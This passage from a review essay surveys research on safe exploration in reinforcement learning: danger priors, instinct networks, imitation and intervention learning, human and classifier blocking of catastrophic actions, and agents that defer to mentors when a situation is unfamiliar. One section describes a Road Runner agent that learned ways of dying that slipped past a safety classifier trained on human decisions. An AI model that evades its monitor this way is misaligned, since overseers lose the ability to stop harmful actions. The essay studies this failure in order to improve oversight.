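For each earlier task, Karimpanal and colleagues' program measures how far an action's value falls below that of the best action in the same state, as a fraction of the best value. It averages these scores across the tasks and multiplies the average by a measure, from 0 to 1, of how closely the tasks agree. Suppose there are four earlier tasks. If walking into the wall scores 1.3 in all of them, the tasks agree perfectly and the result is 1.3. If turning left scores 0.4 in one task and 0 in the other three, the result is just under 0.1. The researchers used a threshold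 of 0.35 in their grid world, so only walking into the wall would count as a danger.

Q-learning produces a value function from these dangers, and this function serves as the prior. When the agent explores in a new task and picks an action whose value in the prior is below average, the program makes it choose again 95% of the time.

Karimpanal and colleagues also calculate how much protection an imperfect prior gives. If one of four actions is unsafe, a perfect prior cuts unsafe exploration to 5% of the usual amount. A prior that recognises 90% of unsafe actions cuts it to about 18%, and one that recognises half cuts it only to 68%. Even the perfect prior deliberately leaves 5%, because the agent has to try every action now and then to be sure of finding the best policy. This is sensible when the penalty is a bump against a wall, but where one mistake is fatal, it can destroy the agent, as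 happened in Cohen and colleagues' grid, where the agents also had to keep trying everything.

The prior also transferred poorly to some changed maps. When the researchers added or removed obstacles, learning a new prior from the old one worked better than starting from scratch. When they moved most of the obstacles two cells up and to the right, it worked slightly worse, and they concluded that such a prior "is not transferable in general". The agent knew only its coordinates in the grid. It had learned that moving up from certain cells was bad, which didn't help once the obstacles had moved. A prior based on what the agent sees around it might transfer better, at least to known hazards in new places.

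### Instinct networks

Grbic and Risi (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts*, divide an agent into two neural networks. The policy network learns the current task by RL. The instinct network stays fixed throughout the agent's life and can suppress the policy network's actions near a hazard. For each direction of movement, it produces an action of its own and a number s between 0 and 1, which combine with the policy network's action like this:

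final action = s × policy action + (1 − s) × instinct action

When s is close to 1, the policy network largely determines the agent's action. Suppose the network is exploring at random near a hazard and outputs a move of 0.08 to the right, towards the danger. If s is 0.1 and the instinct's action is 0.1 to the left, the agent moves 0.082 to the left.

Grbic and Risi produced the instinct by simulated evolution. Each generation had 480 agents, each of which had to learn to reach four goals, one after another, without entering four hazard zones. An agent lost 10 points for every step it took inside a zone. The best tenth became the parents of the next generation, which inherited slightly altered copies of their instincts and starting policies, but nothing the parents had learned during their lives.

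The researchers then let agents learn to reach the goals again and counted how often they entered a hazard zone. The table shows averages over 20 repetitions. A goal score closer to zero is better.

| Agent | Goal score | Hazard violations |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved policy and evolved instinct | −3.9 | 0.05 |
| Evolved policy, never had an instinct | −11.3 | 0.03 |
| RL from scratch | −13.3 | 75.9 |
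| Evolved policy with its instinct switched off | −8.2 | 8.6 |
| Evolved instinct with an untrained policy | −13.7 | 33.4 |

Agents that evolved without an instinct were just as safe, but they often failed to get near the goals. The instinct let the agent explore enough to learn without getting hurt. It protected the agent much less when paired with a policy it had not evolved with. With an untrained policy, the agent still entered hazard zones 33.4 times, less than half as often as with RL from scratch but far from safe.

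Grbic and Risi (2021), in *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, tried to make the instinct work with any policy. They replaced evolution with a cheaper procedure and let the instinct network see which action the policy network was about to take. First they trained a policy to reach a goal in a world without hazards. Then they froze it, added 24 hazard zones and trained the instinct by RL. The policy kept driving into the zones, which gave the instinct plenty of accidents to learn from. Its reward at each step was

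(1 − 100h) × m × (progress towards the goal) × 15

where h is 1 inside a hazard and 0 elsewhere, and m, like s above, is the policy network's share of control. If the policy has full control and gets 0.02 closer to the goal, the instinct earns 0.3 on safe ground but loses 29.7 inside a hazard. It therefore does best by leaving the policy alone except near danger.

The researchers then combined this instinct with untrained policies on two new tasks, pressing buttons and pushing a box. The agents learned both tasks about as well as agents without an instinct, with far fewer collisions. On the button task, the median was 608 collisions in a training run of 64,500 episodes, or about one every 106 episodes. That rate might be acceptable for a robot that bumps into furniture, but not if a collision can kill someone.

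Both experiments used the same kinds of hazard in every task. In the first, the hazards were also in the same places. In the second, their positions changed, but the agent had separate distance sensors that responded only to hazard zones, so it never had to work out what was dangerous. Those sensors would not have detected a new kind of hazard. The 2021 result is therefore good evidence about known hazards in new places, but almost no evidence about new kinds of hazard.

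### Fear of snakes in monkeys

Grbic and Risi took their idea from animals. Rats, for example, avoid a substance in carnivore urine without having to learn to. But some of the best-known experiments on inherited fear suggest that an animal may also need to see another animal's reaction.

Cook and Mineka (1989), in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, studied 22 laboratory-raised monkeys that had never seen a snake. At first, the monkeys readily reached over a toy snake to get food. They then watched videos of other monkeys terrified of a snake. The researchers had edited the videos so that some observers saw the terror directed at a toy snake, while others saw the same behavior directed at artificial flowers.

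After 12 sessions, the monkeys that had seen fear of snakes took much longer to reach over a toy snake and showed more distress. The monkeys that had seen fear of flowers reached over flowers as quickly as over a wooden block. A second experiment, with 20 monkeys, found the same pattern with a toy crocodile in place of the snake and a toy rabbit in place of the flowers. In earlier work, the monkeys had learned about equally well whether snakes or flowers signalled food, so the difference was not due to a general difficulty in learning about flowers.

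These monkeys apparently inherited a readiness to learn the fear, but not the fear itself. They also needed to see the video, but none had to be bitten. One of the two filmed monkeys had also grown up in a laboratory and had learned the fear by watching another monkey. An animal can therefore pass on a warning about something that has never hurt it, which is close to what we want from an AI agent.

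The same bias could hinder learning about a new kind of hazard. If the flowers had been poisonous, the monkeys would have missed a very clear warning. Cook and Mineka note that many people have phobias of snakes, spiders and heights, but few of electrical outlets or guns.

The origin of the bias is less certain. Cook and Mineka had little direct evidence that crocodiles had ever preyed on rhesus monkeys. They also couldn't tell whether monkeys inherit something like an image of a snake or respond to particular features. *Are Humans Prepared to Detect, Fear, and Avoid Snakes?* suggests that primates' fear of snakes is partly innate and partly learned. Month-old capuchin monkeys give alarm calls at live snakes, and they later learn from experience and from others to recognise predators more precisely. The paper also warns against relying too heavily on laboratory tests with simple artificial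 objects.

The evidence from people is weaker. Many experiments have tested whether a learned fear of snakes or spiders fades more slowly than a learned fear of something neutral. Del Giudice reanalysed a review of 23 such studies in *Åhs et al.’s (2018) Systematic review on biological preparedness*. In the original review, only 10 of 27 tests had found a significant difference. Del Giudice argues that most of the studies were too small to detect a weak effect reliably, and that the positive results look too strong to come only from selective reporting. When studies from the group that first reported the effect were excluded, the effect explained only about 1% of the variation in responses. Detecting an effect that small would take roughly 100 to 230 people, but the median study had 54.

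Del Giudice concludes that the effect probably exists but may be too weak to explain phobias. This does not refute the monkey experiments, which tested how fear begins rather than how long it lasts, and used animals that could not have learned about snakes from stories. But we should be careful about using human phobias as proof that evolution can build in knowledge of danger.

### The cost to earlier generations

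Monkeys presumably evolved their fear of snakes as gazelles evolved their fear of lions, through the deaths of earlier animals. Built-in fear would then still be a product of trial and error. Grbic and Risi's evolved instinct also came from trial and error, because agents had to enter the hazard zones and lose points before a safer generation appeared.

This objection is right about where the knowledge comes from, and people who think reward is enough can fairly cite evolved instincts as evidence. But safety depends heavily on who makes the mistakes and where, and a simulated population can make them without hurting anyone.

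Selection also has limits that a simulator can't always remove. It works only when a danger kills some individuals but not others, so a population can't adapt to an event that kills all its members at once. The danger must also recur many times. According to *Are vipers prototypic fear-evoking snakes?*, California ground squirrels can tell venomous rattlesnakes from non-venomous gopher snakes after at least 10 million years as their prey, and they have kept this ability through more than 300,000 years when they needed it much less. Electrical outlets are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them.

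Human designers can write limits that cover some dangers no generation has experienced, as long as somebody thinks of them. For example, an engineer can calculate that a robot's arm would hit a person hard enough to kill, and limit its speed before anyone has died. The engineer's knowledge of physics and anatomy came partly from past accidents, but not from accidents with that robot.

### The bitter lesson

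Sutton has a different objection to built-in knowledge. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that AI researchers keep building human knowledge into their programs. This helps at first, he wrote, but search and learning eventually do better because they are general methods that can use ever more computing power. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

The 1993 robot shows the same pattern on a small scale. The agent without the built-in controllers eventually found a solution 6% better than the other agent's. Singh and colleagues thought safety was worth some loss of performance in many problems. It wouldn't be worth it in a simulator, where crashes do no damage and the extra 6% takes almost nothing to get. A real robot would have had to collide more than 200 times to get the same improvement.

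In Sutton's examples, failures during training, such as a chess program's lost games, don't matter. An agent that isn't allowed to fail must avoid failure from its first step, and more computing power helps only if the agent can fail in simulation first. Sutton's examples are therefore weak evidence against built-in limits for an agent that has to learn in the real world.

The kind of knowledge people build in also matters. In chess, they told programs how to play well, which held the programs back when the advice was poor, but a correct safety limit excludes only unsafe behavior. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* proves that a learning algorithm that would have found the best policy without the paper's safety monitor will still find the best safe policy with it. In a task where one car had to follow another, the agent scored 967 with the monitor and 529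 without it. In the other three tasks, the scores were about the same.

Sutton's argument is much stronger against long lists of specific dangers. The world contains more kinds of danger than any team can write down, and faster computers do not make the list longer. A general method could instead learn a prior from broad data, as pretraining on human text does. That text describes many accidents that the agent would otherwise have to discover for itself.

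## What do human demonstrations and interventions add?

A designer who can't list every danger can still show an agent how to do a job, or take over when the agent is about to make a serious mistake. Few drivers could write down everything they watch for on the road, but they can let a computer record their driving, or sit beside a learner and grab the wheel.

### Why small copying errors grow

The simplest form of imitation learning is behavioral cloning, in which a neural network learns from recordings to predict what the expert did in each situation. The agent doesn't act during this training, so it can't have an accident.

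The agent's errors can compound once it starts acting. Suppose its car drifts 20 cm to the left of the expert's usual path. The expert never drove there, so the recordings contain no example of how to steer back. If the network steers wrongly, the car moves somewhere even less like the recordings, where its next steering output is likely to be worse.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how much harm this can do. Suppose a task takes T steps, each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and the agent departs from the expert's choice with probability ε in the states the expert visits. The agent's expected total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. On a drive of 1,000 steps with ε at 1 in 10,000, an agent that stayed on the expert's path would make 0.1 mistakes on average, yet the bound on the extra penalty is 100. The bound grows with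 the square of T because one early mistake can spoil every later step. If any mistake adds a penalty of 1 to every remaining step, the agent has a 9.5% chance of making one, and the average extra penalty is about 48.

The bound is much lower if the agent can recover. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give it as uTε, where ε is the error rate in the states the agent itself reaches and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can always get the car back on course within a few steps, u might be 5, and the bound falls from 100 to 0.5.

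To achieve a low error rate in those states, they propose an algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The expert drives first, and the agent learns from the recording. Then the agent drives, and the expert records what they would have done in each situation it reaches. The agent trains again on the old and new examples, and the process repeats. After a few rounds, the data includes examples where the car is 20 cm too far left and the expert advises steering right.

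DAgger does less to prevent catastrophes. In its simplest form, the agent stays in control while the expert gives advice, so it actually makes its early mistakes. Ross and colleagues tested it on a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros., where crashes are harmless. The better bound also disappears when recovery is impossible. If one mistake costs 1 on every later step, u can be as high as 1,000, and uTε is back at 100. If the agent drives off a cliff, advice about what to do next comes too late to prevent the fall, as does a penalty.

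Theorists have since revised these bounds in both directions. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that recordings alone can be enough for linear growth. For this to hold, the expert must always do the same thing in the same situation, and the network must use the same weights at every step and be able to represent the expert's policy. Training must also penalize the network heavily for giving a low probability to the expert's action. Under these conditions, advice along the way can't improve the general guarantee, though Foster and his colleagues think it probably still helps in practice.

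That guarantee suits actions an agent can copy exactly, such as chess moves, but a copied steering angle is always slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, construct systems in which such errors grow exponentially with the length of the task, even though small disturbances would die out if nobody steered. At 10% growth per step, for example, a 1 mm error would reach almost 14 metres after 100 steps. They also prove that when the system itself may be unstable, no learning method can rule out such growth from expert recordings alone.

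These are worst cases. In a simulated walking task with continuous actions, Foster and colleagues found that the share of reward an agent lost didn't grow with the length of the task. Simchowitz and colleagues show that simple copying works if the expert can correct disturbances and the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states. But a careful expert may not demonstrate enough of the states near a cliff.

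### Inferring the goal from behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain an expert's behavior, then uses it to train an agent. Typically, a program starts with a candidate reward function, trains an agent on it and compares the agent's behavior with the expert's. It then adjusts the function so that the expert's behavior scores higher, and repeats the process. If the inferred reward function penalizes touching lava, the agent may still avoid lava on a new map, where copying the expert's turns would no longer work.

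Suppose a person takes eight steps around a pool when the direct path would take four, and each step carries a penalty of 1. If the person chose the best route, the extra penalty for crossing the pool must be at least 4. But the detour fits a penalty of 5 just as well as a penalty of 5 million. An agent that infers a penalty of 5 will wade through the next pool if the way around it is 20 steps longer. The person's route also gives no evidence about a barrel of acid in a corner where they had no reason to go.

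A general weakness of learning from experts is that they rarely get into trouble. A thousand hours of careful driving might not include a single skid, in which case an agent couldn't learn from them how to recover from one. The driver may have slowed down before every icy bend, but an agent can't tell from the recording whether the reason was the ice, the bend or something else. Recordings of clumsy drivers would contain more evidence about danger, provided somebody marked what went wrong.

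Inverse RL also requires training an agent on the inferred reward, and the agent may have accidents while it learns unless the training happens in a simulator.

Demonstrations can still give an agent a much safer start than random behavior. Saunders and colleagues accept this, but they warn that any difference between the person and the agent imitating them can lead to unsafe actions, and that further RL training can introduce new ones. In a talk on the same research, *Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently*, Evans calls imitation as a starting point "only safe if perfect". That standard is right wherever a single error can kill, but it is too strict for a setting like an empty car park, where small errors do no harm.

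### A person who blocks dangerous actions

Saunders and colleagues put a human overseer between the agent and its environment. At each step, the agent proposes an action. If the overseer considers it catastrophic, they send a safe action to the environment instead, and the agent receives a penalty. The agent still learns from reward, but it learns that the action is bad from the overseer's judgment rather than from an accident.

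Two of the researchers oversaw play in three Atari games, each slowed down so that the researchers could keep up. After about 4.5 hours, they trained a classifier, the "Blocker", on their decisions, and it took over for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed. They set it to be overcautious because blocking a safe move matters less than allowing a catastrophe.

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Without oversight | With blocking |
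|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle enters a zone near the bottom of the screen | More than 10,000 catastrophes | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | More than 10,000 catastrophes | None |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | 0.005 deaths per frame | 0.0001 deaths per frame |

The agents learned Pong and Space Invaders well despite the blocking. In Road Runner, the death rate fell by a factor of 50, but there were still about 100 deaths per million frames. The researchers had also chosen catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment, so the overseers needed no skill at the games. Many real accidents begin much earlier, as in Evans's example of a truck that is already going too fast on a slippery road.

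For comparison, the "RL only" agents received the same penalties, but nobody stopped them after an initial period of human blocking. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode, so a catastrophe always meant a net loss. In Space Invaders, the learning algorithm limited every reward to 1 or −1, which made the comparison weaker. The penalized agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but their catastrophe rate did not appear to be falling to zero in any of the games.

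To find out why, the researchers counted how often the blocked Pong agent still tried to enter the forbidden zone. They varied whether the agent kept learning and whether it chose its actions partly at random.

| How the agent chose its actions | Still learning? | Attempted catastrophes per game |
|---|---|---|
| Partly at random | Yes | 0.012 |
| Always the most probable action | Yes | 0.079 |
| Partly at random | No | 0.003 |
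| Always the most probable action | No | 0 |

Removing the randomness didn't help while the agent was learning, so random exploration can't be the main cause. The attempts became rarer only when learning stopped. Even after the agent mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a dangerous move kept changing, between one in a billion and three in ten. Saunders and colleagues conclude that the agent was forgetting the danger, as the agents in the hill game did. The table is good evidence that continued learning caused the attempts, though it doesn't show directly what the agent forgot.

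### When the classifier takes over

While a person is watching, the agent has some protection even against a new kind of hazard, because the person may recognise a danger that never appeared in training. After the handover, its only protection is a classifier trained on the person's past decisions.

In Pong, that was enough for the Blocker to stop agents with other designs and learning algorithms every time they tried to enter the forbidden zone, including an agent that earlier training had rewarded for entering it. Evans reports that the Blocker's training examples included no paddle positions beyond a certain point near the zone, yet it also blocked downward moves from there. It had therefore learned to recognise a known hazard from slightly new positions.

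Road Runner was harder because the agent could earn more points by dying at the right moment and replaying part of Level 1. An early Blocker prevented most deaths at first, but after 16 million frames the agent had found a way of dying that looked unlike the Blocker's training examples, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. The agent got past the Blocker by trying many things and having the ones that worked reinforced by reward, which didn't require understanding how the Blocker classified actions.

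A classifier can therefore do well on a random sample of dangerous actions and still fail against a learning agent, because training leads the agent towards whatever mistakes the classifier makes. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the labels for 20,000 frames and then retrained the Blocker, which reduced the death rate from 0.002 to the 0.0001 in the table. Good labels matter a lot, but even the retrained Blocker did not prevent every death.

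### The cost of watching

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's working time as

time to judge one observation × observations per dangerous attempt × dangerous attempts needed

In Pong, a human took 0.8 seconds to judge each observation, one observation in 166 was a dangerous attempt, and the Blocker needed 120 such attempts. The total judging time is 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

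The oversight took little time because the untrained agent kept trying to enter the zone. Once the agent had learned to avoid the danger, it made a dangerous attempt in only about one observation in 100,000. If it had been that careful from the start, the overseer would have needed 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 seconds, or about 110 days without a break, to teach the Blocker one very simple rule. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges, Saunders and colleagues estimate at least a year.

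The better an agent behaves, the more human time it takes to collect examples of its remaining mistakes. Evans reports that test drivers in Google's self-driving cars intervened once every 1,244 miles in 2015 and once every 5,128 miles in 2016. At 30 miles an hour, the 2016 rate works out to about 170 hours of watching per intervention.

One solution is to look for danger on purpose. In Space Invaders, the agent learned to stay at the left of the screen, where it could not shoot the other barriers. The researchers estimated that it would take 70 hours of watching to see enough attempts to shoot them, so they started some games with the agent in the centre or on the right instead. An agent could also seek out catastrophes in a simulator. Or it could call the overseer only when it gets near something unfamiliar, but then it has to recognise the unfamiliar reliably, because no one is watching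 the rest of the time.

### Learning from corrections in robots and cars

More recent systems use interventions to improve the policy itself. The survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) explains that people don't have to demonstrate whole tasks and can concentrate on situations where the robot fails. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) combined demonstrations, corrections and RL in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. Their robots succeeded almost every time after 1 to 2.5 hours of training, about twice as often as robots trained with other methods.

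*π∗₀.₆* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) does something similar with a model pretrained on images, text and tens of thousands of hours of robot demonstrations. The robot attempts a task, a person judges whether it succeeded, and an operator sometimes takes over to correct it. A value function estimates how many steps remain until success. The policy then trains on all the attempts, with each action labelled by whether it made enough progress. Every human correction counts as a good action.

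For assembling boxes, each round of training used 600 attempts without help and 360 with corrections. The method roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso and folding varied laundry. Amin and colleagues found corrections useful for large mistakes, but note that taking over disrupts the task and that even experts correct inconsistently. In a separate test, reward without corrections was enough to fix a known mistake. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot folded a T-shirt with the collar facing up 97% of the time. Learning this way was safe because a badly folded shirt does no harm.

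On the road, people often take over too late. In a driving experiment in *RoG-DAgger* (2026), when the expert took over 0.3 seconds later than planned, the rate of collisions with the road user that had triggered the takeover rose from 11.1% to 28.0%. Taking over earlier than planned brought little further benefit. An agent that copies late corrections may learn to react late.

Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this in *Improving While Deployed*, using 11,162 recordings of people taking over from a driving system on Chinese roads. They created alternative paths by moving each person's correction up to 2.5 seconds earlier. Because some takeovers had been unnecessary, they also created alternatives by varying the system's own plans. A separate network scored the alternatives. When one scored clearly higher than the path the car had taken just before the takeover, the system learned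 from that alternative instead.

They tested the resulting systems in difficult scenes reconstructed from real drives. The original system succeeded in 70.87% of them. Copying the recordings directly raised this to 75.30%, though driving got slightly worse in two of the five types of scene. With the improved examples, the system reached 81.60%. This is a large gain from data that a company already has, but the system still failed in nearly one scene in five, and the other vehicles followed recorded paths instead of reacting to the car.

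Poor corrections are a problem for robots too. *ROVE* (2026) treats human interventions on humanoid robots as a mixture of good and bad examples, because these robots are hard to control remotely. The evidence about how people intervene also comes from small groups. *Q-OIL* (2026), a method for learning from interventions, had four participants in simulation and one for its three tasks on a real robot arm.

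Researchers are also automating the overseer, as Saunders and colleagues did. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, trained a model to detect when a robot arm has stopped making progress and return it to a more promising position. This required 57% fewer human interventions than the best existing methods and raised the average success rate by 8.6%. Both figures matter because, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out, a robot that needs fewer interventions hasn't improved if it also fails more often. A successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), still lets a person override the robot as a separate safety measure.

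Some evidence suggests that corrections help when conditions change. *Human-Guided Online Reward Adaptation* (2026) used occasional interventions to adjust a robot arm's reward as well as its policy. Across six tasks, the method's performance fell 47.6% less than that of competing methods when conditions differed from training, and it needed 28% less human effort.

Very rare dangers remain difficult, and Ren and colleagues leave them to future work. They suggest generating artificial scenarios, because a fleet's recordings contain corrections only for situations its cars have already met. Even in those situations, the person in the car has to notice the danger in time.

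## Can an agent recognise an unfamiliar situation and ask for help?

A person in the car has to keep watching for danger. If the agent could tell when a situation was unfamiliar and ask for help, the person could do something else most of the time. The agent would only need to recognise that nothing it had learned covered the situation. That might be possible even for a new kind of hazard, because the agent wouldn't need to know what the danger was.

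### Treating the reward function as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who is building a robot called Rob. She expects the terrain to be dirt and grass, so she writes a reward function that favours reaching a target quickly and keeping off the grass. Rob then comes to some lava, which has no penalty because Alice never thought of it. A robot that takes her reward function literally will drive straight through the lava if that is the shortest way, and more practice with the same function would not change that.

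Their remedy is for Rob to treat the reward function as evidence about what Alice wants. Designers tend to write reward functions that produce good behavior in the settings they have in mind. So Rob considers many possible true rewards and works out how likely Alice would have been to write her function if each of them were the true one:

probability of the written reward ∝ exp(β × average true reward from following the written one in training)

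A higher β means that Rob trusts Alice more as a designer. If she liked grass, a reward function that kept Rob off it would have done badly on her training maps, and she would probably not have written it. Rob can therefore almost rule out that she likes grass. But those maps had no lava, so Rob would have behaved the same way on them whether a lava cell was worth −10, 0 or 10. Alice's choice of reward function gives him no evidence about lava.

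Rob also has to plan cautiously, because averaging the possible values for lava would ignore the uncertainty about them. Suppose each step subtracts 1 from the score, the direct path takes four steps and crosses one lava cell, and the way round takes eight steps. If the three values for lava are equally likely and average 0, the direct path has the better average score, −4 against −8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead make the robot choose the path with the best worst case. Rob therefore goes round, because the direct path could score −14.

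"Inverse Reward Design" tested a cautious robot in gridworlds with no lava in training and 5% lava in the test. When the robot had a separate signal for each type of terrain, including lava, it avoided the lava reliably. In a harder version, it had only 50 noisy numbers for each cell. It still avoided lava if the reward written by its designer, Alice, worked directly on those numbers. Both the cautious robot and one that took the reward literally did worse when Alice's reward relied on a classifier that sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target, and so could mistake lava for a target.

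This is one of the few experiments in which the hazard was missing from training. But Rob avoided the lava because it was unfamiliar, without learning that lava is bad, and would have avoided an unexpected pot of gold for the same reason. The researchers accept this and expect that robots will have to ask their designers about such cases. The method also fails if none of the rewards the robot considers is close to the true one. They think this is likely if, for example, the robot sees terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue and considers only linear rewards. A follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), assumes only that the program has a prior over the possible true rewards and can approximately update it.

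### Planning for the worst plausible world

Rob was unsure what its designer wanted, but an agent can also be unsure how the world works. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) give their agent a set of world models, each with a probability that the agent updates as evidence comes in. At every step, the agent selects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then plans for the worst case among them.

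Suppose the agent has four models with probabilities of 70%, 20%, 8% and 2%. With β at 95%, it must consider the first three. If pressing an unfamiliar button is worth 0.9 in the first two models but 0 in the third, the agent values pressing it at 0 and prefers a familiar job worth 0.5 in all three. With β at 85%, it would ignore the third model and press the button.

An agent like this could stick to mediocre habits forever, so it also has a mentor who can act on its behalf. To decide whether to let the mentor act, the agent randomly draws one model of the world and one of the mentor, according to the probabilities it assigns them, and calculates how much reward the mentor would get in that world. It defers to the mentor if this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random amount, or if its worst-case value is zero. For example, if the mentor would get 0.8, the agent's worst-case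 value is 0.5 and the random amount is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, the agent defers with a probability of 15%.

In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and almost stops deferring. It can also do better. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and another worth 0.5, the agent eventually chooses the first more than half of the time.

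The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened, such as a first explosion. Suppose the agent gives prior probability w to a world that matches the real one until the first explosion and then gives no reward ever again. The chance that the agent ever causes the first explosion by its own action is then at most (1 − β)/w. The proof reverses the argument about overtaking on a blind bend, where the agent couldn't rule out that the next attempt would bring perfect reward. The pessimist can't rule out the world in which an explosion ends all reward, because that world fits all its evidence so far. While the agent takes that world into account, it values any plan that begins with an explosion at zero, so it picks another plan or defers.

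The theorem applies even if nobody can define the explosion formally or would recognise it at once. But it may require extreme pessimism. If w is one in a million, keeping the bound at 1% requires a β of 0.99999999. Letting the mentor act alone for a while can help, because the evidence raises the probability of both the true world and its doomed copy. Computers could run the agent only with very simple models, and the true world has to be among them. The results on reward and deferring also have no timescale.

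Cohen and Hutter point out a weakness in relying on an overseer to block bad actions, which is that the overseer has to recognise when a strange plan will end badly. A mentor only has to do the job in their own way, and people can be reliably safe at that even if they can't predict how someone else's plan will turn out.

### Leaving doubtful actions to an advisor

Kosoy gets a more definite guarantee from stronger assumptions. In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can pass any decision to an advisor and then see what the advisor did and what happened. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the world and the advisor's behavior. The advisor never enters a trap, and takes the best action with at least some small probability.

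Because the advisor never enters traps, the agent can learn what is safe from the advisor's habits. At regular intervals, the agent draws a hypothesis at random, weighted by probability, and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks that, under every hypothesis it has not discarded, the advisor would sometimes take that action in the same situation. If so, the action must be safe. Otherwise, the agent lets the advisor act. For example, a robot surgeon would hand over to its advisor if, under even one remaining hypothesis, the advisor would never cut at the planned angle.

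The advisor doesn't have to be skilled. It could choose at random among the safe actions, and the agent would still end up far better at the job than the advisor. If the agent optimises reward over roughly the next H steps, its total regret grows as H^(3/4) and the number of delegations as H^(1/4). When H is 100 million, ignoring constants, that gives a regret of 1 million and 100 delegations.

However, both bounds grow slightly faster than N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses, so going from one hypothesis to a thousand multiplies them by more than 30,000. The numbers of states and actions must also be finite, and the designer has to fix the time horizon in advance. The agent can still enter a trap if it has mistakenly discarded the true hypothesis.

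### Borrowing an answer from a similar situation

A car never meets exactly the same scene twice, and nobody can list every world it might be in. Plaut and colleagues replace the list with an assumption about similarity. In their 2024 model, where each payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe on one step, the agent's regret is

product of the mentor's payoffs − product of the agent's payoffs

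If the mentor's payoff is 0.9999 on each of 1,000 steps and the agent's is 0.999, the mentor has about a 90% chance of surviving and the agent about 37%, so the regret is about 0.54. The agent never observes these payoffs, because in reality people can see whether a crash happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from what the mentor does when asked.

Their assumption, local generalization, is that the mentor's answer for one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one:

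|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

Here μ(x, a) is the payoff of action a in situation x, and m(x) is the mentor's action there. The left side is how much the payoff in x changes if the agent uses the mentor's action for x′ instead. The constant L limits how fast that difference can grow with the distance between x and x′. For example, an agent might have seen what a doctor does about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray and now meet a 3.1 mm spot. If L is 0.01 per millimetre, copying the doctor's action adds at most 0.001 to the risk. If the risk of cancer jumped at exactly 3 mm, size alone would be a poor measure of distance, and the two spots would have to count as far apart.

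This assumption alone doesn't make it safe for an agent to ask for help only rarely. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which the agent asks shrinks to zero as runs get longer, its worst-case regret approaches 1. This means that in some world, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid.

In their proof, every situation is a point on a line from 0 to 1, and the line is divided into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions has no risk, and a coin toss decides which. The other has a small risk, which is highest in the middle of the section and falls to zero at its edges. An answer in one section gives no information about any other.

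Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent asks for help 1,000 times in a run of a million steps. It has to guess in at least 90% of the sections, so it makes about 450,000 mistakes. Each mistake adds an average risk of 1 in 40,000, and together they cut the agent's chance of survival to about 1 in 77,000.

### Asking less as the agent learns

That proof needs mentors whose behavior can be arbitrarily complicated. The positive theorem rules them out by assuming the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of fairly simple policies.

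One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of answers. For example, the class of all rules of the form "brake if the obstacle is closer than d metres" has a VC dimension of 1. At any single distance, some of these rules brake and others don't, but no rule brakes for a far obstacle and not for a nearer one. In the example with the sections, the VC dimension is 10,000, and it keeps growing as the runs get longer.

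Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose total regret and share of steps spent asking for help both go to zero as runs get longer. This holds if the VC dimension is finite and the situations are random enough that an adversary can't aim at exact points. The second condition is unnecessary if a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, is finite, but it can be infinite even for a class as simple as the braking rules.

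At each step, the 2025 version of the algorithm first uses a default method to propose an action. This could be a weighted vote among candidate policies, in which a policy loses weight whenever it turns out to disagree with the mentor. The agent then searches for earlier situations where it asked for help because the situation was unfamiliar, and where the mentor chose the proposed action. If the nearest of these is within a distance ε of the current situation, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it asks the mentor and does what the mentor says. It also asks at random now and then, to check the candidate policies.

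The distance check counts only situations in which the mentor took the same action. If the mentor turned left a metre from where a car is now, that is no evidence that the car can safely go straight on. The default method keeps the number of mistakes low, and the distance check limits the added risk from each mistake to Lε. With 50 mistakes, L = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the total added risk is at most 0.005.

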